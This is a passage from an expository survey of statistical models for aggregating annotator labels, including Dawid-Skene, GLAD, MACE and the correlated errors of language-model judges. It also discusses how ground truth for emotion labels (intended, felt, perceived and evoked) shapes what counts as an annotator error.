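A *posterior predictive check* tests for such gaps. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial sets of responses, then compares a statistic of the artificial data with the same statistic of the real data. If the real value lies far outside the artificial range, the model does not fit the data in that respect. Which gaps the check detects depends on the statistic. With *d* at 0.5, the model predicts that half of all items will split four to one, while the real data contain no such splits. A check of each annotator's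 yes votes would not detect this error, because the model correctly predicts that each annotator says yes half the time.

Han and colleagues ran checks of this kind on the dentists' X-ray data and on a set of nearly 3,000 sentence pairs judged by almost 200 online workers. In both, the Dawid-Skene model, which assumes independent errors, predicted more items with middling numbers of yes votes than there really were. Adding a difficulty for each item brought the predictions closer to the data, although no model fitted the online workers' responses well.

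Hard items and opinion groups can both make annotators agree more than the model predicts. Hard items should produce correlated errors among annotators in general, while opinion groups should concentrate the extra agreement within certain sets of people. Comparing observed and predicted agreement for each pair of annotators would therefore be more informative than comparing vote totals. This requires pairs who have labelled many of the same items, which is uncommon when hundreds of online workers each label a few. It also requires at least two members of the smaller group on an item, since one dissenter has nobody to agree with.

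A latent class model with four classes would fit the example perfectly, with one class for each pattern. Within a class everyone's answer is certain, so conditional independence holds. No other four-class solution fits, because a class that covered two of the patterns would also predict mixtures of them that never occur. However, two of the classes consist of items to which one group says yes and the other says no, and nothing in the fit says which answer is correct, or that either is. The classes describe patterns of opinion. Even that reading assumes that the groups differ sincerely, because the same four patterns would appear if the two members of the smaller group had learned the task from the same faulty instructions. (Some models instead give each group its own true labels, as a later section explains.)

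### Language models that share their errors

Language models provide another test of independence. Researchers often have several models label the same items, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. A response counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

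The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent annotators:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of annotators and ρ is the average correlation. For nine annotators and a correlation of 0.39 the result is about 2.2. Adding more annotators with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

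Learning each model's error matrix did not help. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of these items and majority vote on 72.0%. Kohli estimates that independent annotators with the same error matrices would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for differences in difficulty. Some of the 51 shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included many items that divided the human annotators. That explanation is less plausible for RewardBench, a set of paired AI responses in which one is known to be better. There the correlation was 0.44, and the Dawid-Skene model and majority vote both scored 92.7%.

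More accurate language models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models were right on 66% on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the errors of a stronger model and a weaker one was only 0.07.

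On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the three stronger models matched the reference label only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. It is less clear here that the models were wrong. They may share a standard for safe answers that differs from the human labellers' standard, which would make them more like a group of people who share an opinion than a set of careless annotators.

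An average correlation can also hide such a group. Hossain and colleagues find that when errors are concentrated in a few annotators, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

Kohli concludes that no way of weighting the votes could extract a third independent opinion from the nine models. That may be too strong as a general claim, because dependence can itself carry information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves this with an extreme case in which every annotator says yes half the time whatever the true label. Each annotator is useless alone, but they tend to answer alike when the true label is yes and not when it is no. A rule that predicts yes when the votes are lopsided approaches perfect accuracy as annotators are added, while a rule that assumes conditional independence can only guess the more common label.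 The paper also proves that even when each annotator is better than chance, a rule that assumes conditional independence can keep making errors however many annotators there are, because they sometimes make the same mistake together and the rule counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

The Dawid-Skene model can still be useful for language models. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) used it to combine scores from five models of unequal quality on 1,600 news summaries. The combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average. With only 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. On a five-point scale, each annotator's error matrix has 25 entries, and 50 items provide little information about most of them.

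Dawid-Skene also assumes that each annotator's error matrix is stable, which may not hold for language models. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changing the prompt's wording or the language model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. An error matrix estimated for one prompt may therefore not apply to another, so it is safer to treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate annotator.

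### What human labels can anchor

In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, two language models labelled code comments by the kind of task for which the programmer had used AI. There were seven labels, six for kinds of task and one for false matches, so the models' paired labels supply only 48 free proportions for estimating 90 unknowns. With no third annotator, the remaining information therefore had to come from the 400 human labels that started the fit and from a prior that favoured accurate annotators.

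The two language models disagreed on a third of the 35,278 comments, so the combined labels depended heavily on those human labels. On 100 further comments with human labels, the combined labels had an agreement coefficient of 0.70, which is respectable. But bug fixing made up 6.5% of the identifiable tasks in the human-labelled sample and only 1.5% in the full collection. Since the sample was drawn at random from the same collection, the language models seem likely to have missed many of the bug fixes. The study instead takes the lower figure as a sign that programmers seldom ask AI to fix bugs.

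Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels for any panel of language models, both to measure accuracy and to find shared mistakes. This works when the trusted labels are correct, but on divisive items someone still has to decide whose labels to trust. If the larger group supplies them, the smaller group's measured accuracy will still be 1 − *d*. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models as annotators where disagreement between human experts is meaningful.

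## Competence, difficulty and spamming around one true label

In a Dawid-Skene model, every wrong answer comes from the error matrix of the annotator who gave it. In later models, errors can also come from hard items, annotators who stop trying, and annotators who attend to different features of the same item. These models can account for more kinds of disagreement, but they still assume that each item has one true label, so when two answers conflict, at least one is an error.

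### Learning about one annotator from the others

The priors described earlier steady the estimates for annotators with few labels, but the researcher has to choose how strong to make them. The *hierarchical* Dawid-Skene model estimates the prior from the other annotators instead. In the version that Paun and colleagues use, each annotator has a score *bⱼ*(*k*, *l*) for every pair of true label and response:

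*bⱼ*(*k*, *l*) ~ Normal(μ(*k*, *l*), σ(*k*, *l*))

θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *l*) = exp(*bⱼ*(*k*, *l*)) / ∑*ₘ* exp(*bⱼ*(*k*, *m*))

The annotators' scores vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the lower formula converts them into the probabilities of the error matrix. If the annotators are much alike, σ is small and the model's estimate for a new annotator is close to μ. A larger σ gives more weight to each annotator's own responses.

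Like the original, this model accounts for disagreement that comes from each annotator's stable habits of error, but it needs fewer labels from each person. Both models treat the same answers as errors. Someone with unusual opinions will look average after a few labels and inaccurate after many.

### Ability and difficulty

Some items are harder than others for everyone. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD, which gives each annotator an ability α*ⱼ* and each item an easiness β*ᵢ*. The probability of a correct label is a logistic function of their product:

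Pr(*yᵢⱼ* is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α*ⱼ*β*ᵢ*))

An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 90% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2.2 and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.4. As easiness approaches 0, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. An annotator with an ability of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label.

Difficulty matters because a Dawid-Skene model averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard items. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 annotators labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The bad annotators are therefore right 77% of the time overall, so in a Dawid-Skene model about three of their votes cancel one from a good annotator. On the hard images it should take about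 18. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then almost never fail, so the ratio was presumably the reverse.)

In a test of GLAD on real judgements, twenty online workers looked at 160 photographs of smiles and decided whether each was a Duchenne smile, the kind associated with enjoyment. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs and majority vote on 72%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 64%. The contraction of a muscle around the eyes distinguishes a Duchenne smile from other smiles. This is a physical fact that an untrained observer can easily miss, so the idea of difficulty fits this task well.

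GLAD can account for disagreement concentrated on particular items, but not for an annotator's tendency to favour one label, because it treats an annotator as equally likely to label a given item correctly whichever label is true, as Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*. This is a problem when one label is rare. Across 16 two-label datasets, GLAD found on average 72% of the items with the rarer label, slightly fewer than majority vote, while Dawid-Skene found 81%. Singer and colleagues' own model, which has a separate ability and difficulty for each label, found 86%. But its accuracy averaged over the two labels was barely higher than Dawid-Skene's (84.7% against 84.4%), because a loss on the common label offset most of its gain on the rare one.

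In GLAD, difficulty can lower a competent annotator's accuracy to chance but not below it. *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Paun and Simpson, 2021) describes an alternative by Bob Carpenter that subtracts difficulty from ability before applying the logistic function. A hard enough item can then make most competent annotators choose the wrong answer, as a trick question does.

### Knowing or guessing

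Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were more concerned with workers who click through tasks for the money. In their model, an annotator facing an item either knows the answer, with probability *cⱼ*, or spams. Annotators who know the answer give it. Annotators who spam choose label *l* with probability *gⱼ*(*l*), whatever the item:

Pr(*yᵢⱼ* = *l* | true label *k*) = *cⱼ* [*l* = *k*] + (1 − *cⱼ*) *gⱼ*(*l*)

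The square bracket equals 1 if the response matches the true label and 0 otherwise. MACE assumes that annotators who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of real annotators, but they accept the assumption because a model with many parameters can fit coincidences in the data. They leave out item difficulty for the same reason. With four labels, MACE estimates four numbers for each annotator, compared with 12 for Dawid-Skene.

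MACE accounts for answers that have nothing to do with the item, but it also treats every other departure from the true label as spamming. The annotator described earlier hears anger in 95% of angry clips and 40% of neutral ones. With two labels, *cⱼ* equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, here 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55. MACE therefore describes this person as knowing the answer 55% of the time and otherwise choosing "angry" 89% of the time. A Dawid-Skene matrix with the same probabilities could describe a careful listener with a low threshold for anger. Both descriptions give every response the same probability, so we cannot tell from the labels which is right. This also helps explain why Paun and Simpson found that the two models inferred identical labels for the 800 sentence pairs mentioned earlier, 743 of them correct.

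Where items have correct answers, *cⱼ* measures an annotator's accuracy well. On three datasets with expert labels, Hovy and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each annotator labelled correctly. An annotator's rate of agreement with others correlated at only 0.73 to 0.81. These results used a prior that favours values of *cⱼ* near 0 and 1, on the assumption that annotators either try or don't.

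### One item split 60 to 40

Suppose that 100 annotators label a clip, 60 as "angry" and 40 as "neutral", and that the true label under both models is "angry". GLAD can explain the split by difficulty, with all 100 annotators listening to the clip and 40 of them missing the anger. If everyone has an ability of 1 and the clip has an easiness of 0.4, each annotator has a 60% chance of being right.

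MACE has no difficulty parameter and assumes that anyone who knows the answer gives it, so under the model all 40 neutral responses must come from spamming. If spammers choose the two labels equally often, 40 wrong guesses imply about 40 correct ones. That would mean about 80 of the annotators were guessing and only about 20 knew the answer.

Both models still label the clip as anger. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and anger has 20 more votes than neutral. If the two labels are equally common, the odds in favour of anger are therefore 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Neither model can represent a clip in which 60% of people hear anger, 40% don't, and nobody is wrong.

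Responses to other clips can favour one explanation. If the same people are nearly unanimous elsewhere, GLAD fits better, because easiness can vary between clips while *cⱼ* cannot. If the same 40 people dissent repeatedly, MACE can fit by lowering their *cⱼ*, but an opinion group would also produce this pattern.

In the earlier example of two opinion groups who made no mistakes, a fifth of the items were divisive. MACE would estimate that members of the smaller group spam on 40% of items, since it assumes a lucky guess for every wrong one. GLAD would make the divisive items so hard that the smaller group could only guess at them, and would give the larger group enough ability to be right even there. Both would accept the larger group's answers as true. (NUTMEG, a later extension of MACE, gives each group its own true labels.)

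### Adding the features of the item

GLAD and MACE use only the labels. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, also use measured features of each item, such as the size and shape of a lesion in a medical scan. They train a classifier on these features while estimating the annotators' error rates. For labels 1 and 0, the likelihood is

Pr(*y* | *x*) = ∏*ᵢ* [*pᵢ* ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(1, *yᵢⱼ*) + (1 − *pᵢ*) ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(0, *yᵢⱼ*)]

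where *pᵢ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·*xᵢ*)), *xᵢ* is the item's list of features and *w* the weights that the classifier learns. This is the Dawid-Skene likelihood with one change: the classifier's prediction *pᵢ* replaces the prevalence. In each round, EM now refits the classifier along with the error rates.

The classifier acts like an extra annotator. If it gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, it cancels out two annotators of 75% accuracy who both answer 0. When annotators disagree on an item, the model can therefore use the item's similarity to clearer ones to choose a label. Raykar and colleagues tested the model on 75 breast lesions that four radiologists had assessed and biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. The classifier ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 88% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on majority votes and 91% for one trained on the biopsy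 results. The estimated labels improved much less, from 93.7% to 94.4% on the same measure.

Raykar and colleagues call the radiologists' labels "subjective", meaning possibly noisy versions of a gold standard. A radiologist who sincerely believes that a lesion is benign is wrong if the biopsy finds cancer. If the labels were preferences, the same method could learn which features the larger group of annotators likes and use them to overrule the others, even on items that nobody in the larger group had labelled.

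Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, come closer to modelling a difference of view. Their model places each item at a point *xᵢ* in a space of features, which it infers from the labels instead of measuring. Each annotator has a set of weights *wⱼ* for those features and a threshold τ*ⱼ*:

Pr(*yᵢⱼ* = yes) = Φ(*wⱼ*·*xᵢ* − τ*ⱼ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two annotators with different weights can disagree predictably about the same item because each follows a consistent rule.

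Welinder and colleagues created such a difference on purpose. They showed annotators 200 pictures of "greebles", artificial creatures of two classes that differed on average in both height and colour. They told some annotators to go by height and others by colour, and the model recovered the two groups from the yes-or-no labels alone. In another test, online workers said whether each of 240 photographs contained a duck. The fitted weights suggested at least three groups: people who accepted only ducks, people who also accepted grebes, and people who also accepted both grebes and geese. The model's labels were right for 75% of the photographs, compared with 68% for majority vote and 60% for GLAD. GLAD probably did badly because it cannot represent someone who is accurate on ducks but inaccurate on other birds, as a person who accepts every grebe is.

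The model accounts for disagreement between people who attend to different features, and the paper suggests using it to discover "schools of thought". But it gives each item one true class and measures every school against that class. This is reasonable for identifying ducks, because a grebe is not a duck whatever the annotator thinks. If one group of listeners judged anger by loudness and another by the speaker's words, the model might identify both groups, but it would still assign a single label to a clip in which the two cues conflicted.

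### Six models on four datasets

Paun and colleagues compared six models on the four datasets described earlier. Three were Dawid-Skene, its hierarchical version and MACE. The others were a *pooled* model with one error matrix for all annotators, a model with item difficulty but no differences between annotators, and a model with both annotator ability and item difficulty. They measured each model's accuracy against expert labels, how well it predicted responses left out of the fit, and how closely its estimates of annotators' accuracy matched their real accuracy. The table gives the first two measures for the two larger datasets. Prediction scores closer to zero are better.

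| Model | Accuracy, sentence pairs | Accuracy, online game | Prediction, sentence pairs | Prediction, online game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Pooled | 0.89 | 0.87 | −5.93 | −4.67 |
| Difficulty only | 0.89 | – | −5.97 | – |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 | −4.98 | −2.99 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 | −4.86 | −3.52 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 | −4.71 | −3.02 |
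| Ability and difficulty | 0.93 | – | −4.79 | – |

Models that allowed annotators to differ did best. Modelling item difficulty alone did no better than majority vote, and adding difficulty to annotator ability made little difference, although Paun and colleagues could not fit the difficulty models to the sparse game data. In the smallest dataset, half the annotators had labelled 20 items or fewer. Dawid-Skene fitted chance patterns in these few labels and predicted the missing responses worst of the six models (−1.19, against −0.63 for the hierarchical version).

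The hierarchical model did poorly on the game, and its estimates of players' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.88 for plain Dawid-Skene. It assumes that annotators scatter around one average, which does not suit the game's mix of strong and weak players. Paun and colleagues suggest a prior with several peaks, and Paun and Simpson describe a model of this kind that sorts annotators into communities. On the sentence pairs, it put 88% of annotators in an accurate community and 12% in one that recognised only 37% of the cases where the second sentence followed from the first. The communities share one set of true labels, so the smaller one counts as biased in the model, although its members may have had a stricter idea of what "follows" means.

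A newer comparison gives more support to modelling difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that subtract difficulty from ability on six datasets. These models gave the best labels on four, though by small margins. Every dataset in both comparisons had reference answers, so neither shows how the models perform when annotators report feelings or preferences.

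### Difficulty is not subjectivity

People can miss the answer to a hard item, whereas a divisive item has no answer that all the opinion groups share. In Paun and Simpson's example of a hard item, the text describes EU membership as a strategic necessity for Turkey, and annotators judge whether it follows that Turkey is to join the EU. It does not, because a country can need to join and never do so. Most people who answered yes would probably accept this once someone pointed it out, but no such correction would settle the disagreement about physically disciplining a pet.

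These models estimate difficulty from disagreement, so a difficulty parameter cannot distinguish confused annotators from annotators with firm and opposite views. An even split makes an item look hard in either case.

These models measure ability by agreement with the estimated true labels, so agreement among the ablest annotators is not reliable evidence that an item is hard rather than divisive. In the two-group example, members of the larger group count as the ablest annotators and always agree with one another, so every divisive item looks like a hard item that only the experts get right. Avoiding this circularity requires a separate measure of ability, such as performance on items whose answers nobody disputes, where the smaller group would do as well as the larger.

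Wullschleger and colleagues estimated annotators' ability with and without the reference answers, and the estimates agreed closely on five of their six datasets. That is reassuring for factual tasks, but they warn that ability scores could be biased against annotators with valid minority views. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes this bias in safety labels, where a Dawid-Skene model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

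The distinction between hard and divisive items affects what to do with a contested item. An expert can settle a hard item, but the expert's answer to a divisive one is just another opinion. Some items are both hard and divisive. For example, annotators may miss the sarcasm in a post, and those who notice it may disagree about whether the post is offensive. More careful reading would reduce disagreement about the sarcasm but not about the offence, yet a single difficulty parameter covers both.

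## What an emotion label is a label of

Whether an annotator can be wrong about a recording depends on what the label is supposed to report. Suppose a director tells an actor to read a line fearfully. The *intended* emotion is fear, but the actor has read the line forty times, and the *felt* emotion is boredom. A listener hears sadness in the voice, which is the *perceived* emotion, and feels pity, which is the *evoked* emotion. All four labels are correct because each reports something different.

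Researchers do not use terms such as "felt emotion" consistently. *Affective Image Content Analysis* (2021), a review of research on images and emotion, uses "induced" or "felt" for what a viewer feels, and "expected" for what the creator wanted the viewer to feel. In other papers, "felt emotion" means the speaker's own emotion.

Annotators can confuse the questions too. *EmoGenie* (2026), which tests AI-generated images, gives annotators definitions and worked examples to help them separate a depicted person's emotion from their own. This precaution is sensible because anger, disgust, fear and sadness are possible answers to both questions. An annotator asked about the emotion on a furious face may report their own fear instead, and a Dawid-Skene model would record a tendency to mistake anger for fear. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) asks only one of the two questions about each video, which reduces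 the confusion but makes it impossible to compare the two answers for the same video.

### What an actor was told to express

An intended emotion fits the shared-truth assumption well because the instruction is on record, and any listener who names a different emotion is wrong about what was intended. However, such records exist mainly for acted speech. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists the source of the labels in 35 collections of emotional speech. It lists only intended labels for 24 of the 28 acted collections, and only perceived labels for all seven collections from podcasts, television and online media.

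Instructing an actor to portray an emotion does not guarantee that the performance conveys it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compares intended and perceived labels for the same recordings. It uses Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 clips in which 431 speakers acted six emotions and a neutral state, with 986 clips of each. Five listeners judged each clip. Individual judgements matched the intended label 66.4% of the time. The most common judgement for each clip, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, matched it 79.1% of the time.

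| Votes for the winning emotion | Clips | Winner matches the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 87% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 66% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60% |
| 2 of 5, no tie | 416 | 48% |

These figures support the idea behind Dawid-Skene models. Voting corrected many individual mistakes, and the more the listeners agreed, the more often they were right about the instruction.

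On about 250 clips, four of the five listeners agreed on an emotion that the speaker had not been asked to convey. It is more likely that the speaker failed to convey the intended emotion than that four people misheard in the same way, so their label probably describes the sound correctly even though it doesn't match the instruction. Oddly, no clip received five votes for an unintended emotion. The collectors may have removed such clips, in which case the match rates are slightly too high.

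Clips also differ in how clearly they convey an emotion. If every judgement had the same 66.4% chance of matching the instruction, about 890 clips would have five matching votes, half the actual number. Differences between emotions, which an error matrix allows for, probably explain only part of the excess. The winning label matched the instruction for 92% of neutral clips but only 67% of fearful ones, and listeners most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness. Poor sound explains little of the disagreement, since leaving out judgements flagged for bad audio raised Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.476 to 0.501.

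Giordano and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of label. Averaged over the seven labels, the best classifier for intended emotion found 82.5% of the clips with a given label, and the best one for the listeners' winning emotion found 74.6%. They warn that the higher score does not make the intended labels better, because the two scores measure success at different tasks.

### What the speaker felt

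What a speaker felt is also a single fact, the same for every annotator, and the usual evidence for it is the speaker's own report. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Li and colleagues compared the two sets of labels using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if annotators find most of the author's labels and add few of their own. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

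Five language models scored 0.40. They found more of the authors' labels than the human annotators did, but their own labels were correct no more often. All these scores are low, although matching an author on 28 categories is hard. The authors also marked the emotions they thought their posts *expressed*, so their labels may reflect what they intended as much as what they felt.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) shows that annotators can agree with one another much more than with the person they are describing. In the experiment, 179 people chatted with a customer service agent that was supposedly automated but was actually a person. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their first conversation. Three annotators who labelled the same messages agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.61, but their average agreement with the participants was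 0.21.

The annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96. Yet in 56% of the cases where an annotator or the participant reported gratitude, only the annotator did. Labat and colleagues suggest that the annotators relied on phrases such as "thank you", which people also write out of politeness. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to these labels would estimate that all three annotators recognise gratitude almost perfectly. That estimate would be reasonable if the label describes what a message expresses, but badly wrong if it describes what the writer felt.

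Self-reports have their own errors. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) calls an outsider's label for an author's emotion "pseudo ground truth", but notes that people may misremember what they felt and that some report positive emotions more readily than others. It proposes inducing an emotion experimentally before people write, which helps only if the procedure produces that emotion in them. Labat's participants were playing customers in invented scenarios, so how much gratitude or anger they felt is unclear.

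### What listeners hear and what viewers feel

Perceived emotion is a fact about each listener. A clip can still have a shared true label if that label is defined as the emotion most people in some population hear in it. Such a label is useful for designing a voice assistant or searching an archive for angry speech, but it depends on the population.

If an emotion label is defined as what most people hear in a clip, a few listeners may not be enough to determine it. When 60% of a population hears anger and 40% hears a neutral voice, a majority of five random listeners will choose "neutral" 32% of the time. A Dawid-Skene model could reduce that risk by learning from other clips which listeners usually side with the majority. Its error rates would then measure how often each listener disagrees with the majority. A posterior of 0.99 for anger would mean a 99% probability that most people hear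 anger, even if 40% of them don't.

Evoked emotion is the hardest to fit to the model. An annotator who reports feeling pity may be careless or have misunderstood the question, but no fact about the picture can make a sincere report wrong. The best candidate for a shared truth is again a population's typical response. The International Affective Picture System, a set of 1,182 photographs for psychology experiments, gives the average and standard deviation of ratings from about 100 people. The average is well defined, but a viewer's rating can be far from it without being a mistake.

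In *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues, 2025), 73 people watched 84 clips of actors and rated both the emotion in each clip and the emotion they felt. Personality scores improved predictions of what viewers felt, as one would expect if the response depends partly on the viewer.

### One emotion or several

A Dawid-Skene model for a list of emotions assumes that each item has exactly one of them, but people often report more than one. According to *On the Enjoyment of Sad Music*, the meta-analysis *Eliciting mixed emotions* examined 63 studies and concluded that feeling positive and negative emotions together is a robust and measurable experience.

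Some psychologists doubt that emotions blend. One objection is that a person who seems happy and sad at once is really happy about one event and sad about another. *The Dominance of Blended Emotions* notes that combinations of similar emotions, such as excitement and pride, are less controversial. The dispute matters less for labelling than for psychology, because a clip of someone who is happy about one thing and sad about another still needs two labels.

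Suppose a speaker in a clip is both angry and sad, but each of five annotators may choose only one emotion. Three choose anger and two choose sadness. All five have named an emotion that is present, but the model must treat one emotion as correct and count the other answers as errors. Mixed emotions violate the model's assumption that each clip has one true emotion, even when everyone hears the clip the same way. If the annotators could choose both emotions, they might agree completely.

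### What a score of 0.5 means in BoLD

One remedy is to ask about each emotion separately. Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *ARBEE*, did this for BoLD, a collection of 9,876 film clips showing 13,239 characters. They aimed for five online workers per character, and each worker marked which of 26 emotions the character expressed. Luo and colleagues then ran a Dawid-Skene model on each emotion, with "present" and "absent" as the possible true labels, and used a score of 0.5 as the cutoff for "present".

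A character in BoLD can therefore be both sad and affectionate. But the shared-truth assumption remains, because in the model each emotion is either present or absent for everyone. The score is the posterior probability that the emotion is present, so a score of 0.5 means that presence and absence are equally probable under the model, not that half the workers saw the emotion or that the character showed it weakly.

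The number of votes that a score of 0.5 requires can also differ between emotions. Suppose 5% of characters show a subtle emotion, and workers mark it for 40% of the characters who have it and 3% of those who don't. If two of five workers mark it, the odds that it is present are

(0.05/0.95) × (0.40/0.03)² × (0.60/0.97)³ ≈ 2.2

which gives a score of 0.69, so the emotion counts as present although most workers did not see it. Now suppose 30% of characters show a more obvious emotion, which workers mark for 80% of the characters who have it and 15% of those who don't. Two votes then give a score of only 0.14, and it takes three to pass the cutoff. Anyone who trains a classifier on the thresholded labels is using "present" for different levels of agreement without knowing it.

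Annotators agreed little on some emotions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.385 for happiness but 0.030 for yearning, and it averaged 0.154 over the 26 emotions, compared with 0.863 for the character's gender. Because the model has so little agreement to learn from for yearning, its score for that emotion depends heavily on its assumptions.

Luo and colleagues distinguish "dishonest" workers, who give useless answers for money, from "exotic" ones, who are honest but differ from most people. They acknowledge that exotic workers' answers can be useful. Even so, they admitted only people with above-average scores on an empathy questionnaire, partly to reduce the number of exotic workers. BoLD's labels thus describe how people with high empathy scores perceive the characters. The Dawid-Skene model makes no such distinction, since either kind of worker simply gets a poor error matrix. (For the numerical ratings,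 Luo and colleagues used a method by Ye and colleagues that tries to separate the two.)

### Culture, mood and context

Luo and colleagues also tested whether workers from different backgrounds perceive the same emotions. Nine control clips had more than 300 annotations each, and valence ratings differed by ethnicity on seven of them. In one clip, Asian workers rated a character's valence at 5.56 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.41 for White workers and 4.12 for African American workers. Differences in how the groups use a ten-point scale could explain part of this gap. But ethnicity was also significantly related to which emotions workers marked in 17 of 234 tests, when fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Gender and age made little difference.

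*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, and suggests that people learn from their culture how to read faces. Annotators from different cultures could therefore form groups with different opinions, and a Dawid-Skene model would tend to favour the larger group.

The same person can also label the same item differently on different occasions, whereas a Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator one fixed error matrix. *What's in a Face?* describes an experiment in which people judged faces more negatively after a procedure that lowered their mood than after one that raised it. *Low mood, not anxiety, connected with micro facial expression recognition* found that people with more symptoms of depression were more sensitive to sad faces, and found weaker evidence that they mistook neutral faces for sad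 ones. *Masked emotions* points out that studies disagree. A lasting low mood would do little harm to the model, because an error matrix describes stable biases. If the annotator's mood changes during the work, the matrix averages over the changes.

The order of the items also affects the labels. In *Opposing serial dependencies revealed for sequences of auditory emotional stimuli*, Van der Burg, Baart and colleagues (2024) played people sentences in voices that ranged from happy to fearful. When people rated every sentence, their ratings shifted towards the emotion of the previous one. If all annotators hear the clips in the same order, their ratings shift in the same direction, and the model treats the resulting agreement as evidence about the true label. Shuffling the clips separately for each annotator would make these errors closer to independent.

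Context can change what annotators perceive. In the study of professional actors, viewers interpreted the photographs differently when they also read the scenario. A face alone and the same face with its scenario may therefore need different true labels, even for one population of viewers.

### Relabelling and discarding

Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, checked the labels in a popular collection of face photographs, each labelled by a single annotator. They chose 800 confusing pictures, 100 for each of eight labels, and had 13 people label them again. Of the 10,400 new votes, 83% differed from the original label. Votes unrelated to the original labels would have differed 87.5% of the time, so the original labels barely predicted the new ones. This is weak evidence about the rest of the collection, because Kim and Wallraven deliberately picked difficult faces.

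They take the result as a sign that the original labels are poor, which is reasonable if the aim is to record what most people see. But a photograph from the internet rarely comes with a record of what the person felt or intended, so we cannot tell from the new votes whether the first annotator was wrong about either. The new annotators chose "neutral" and "happy" much more often than these appeared in the original labels. They also agreed more on valence, or how pleasant an expression is, than on its category (the average correlation between two people was 0.865 for valence and 0.550 for category).

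Studies of the podcast corpus tend to discard contested clips, which can lose a lot of data. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) calculated how much data two common rules discard. A *majority rule* keeps a clip only if more than half the votes go to one emotion. A *plurality rule* keeps it if one emotion has more votes than any other. Both then ignore the votes for other emotions. The table gives the losses for the podcast corpus and two collections of acted English speech.

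| Collection | Clips lost, majority | Ratings lost, majority | Clips lost, plurality | Ratings lost, plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 45% | 60% | 20% | 49% |
| CREMA-D | 36% | 53% | 9% | 41% |
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 49% | 25% | 46% |

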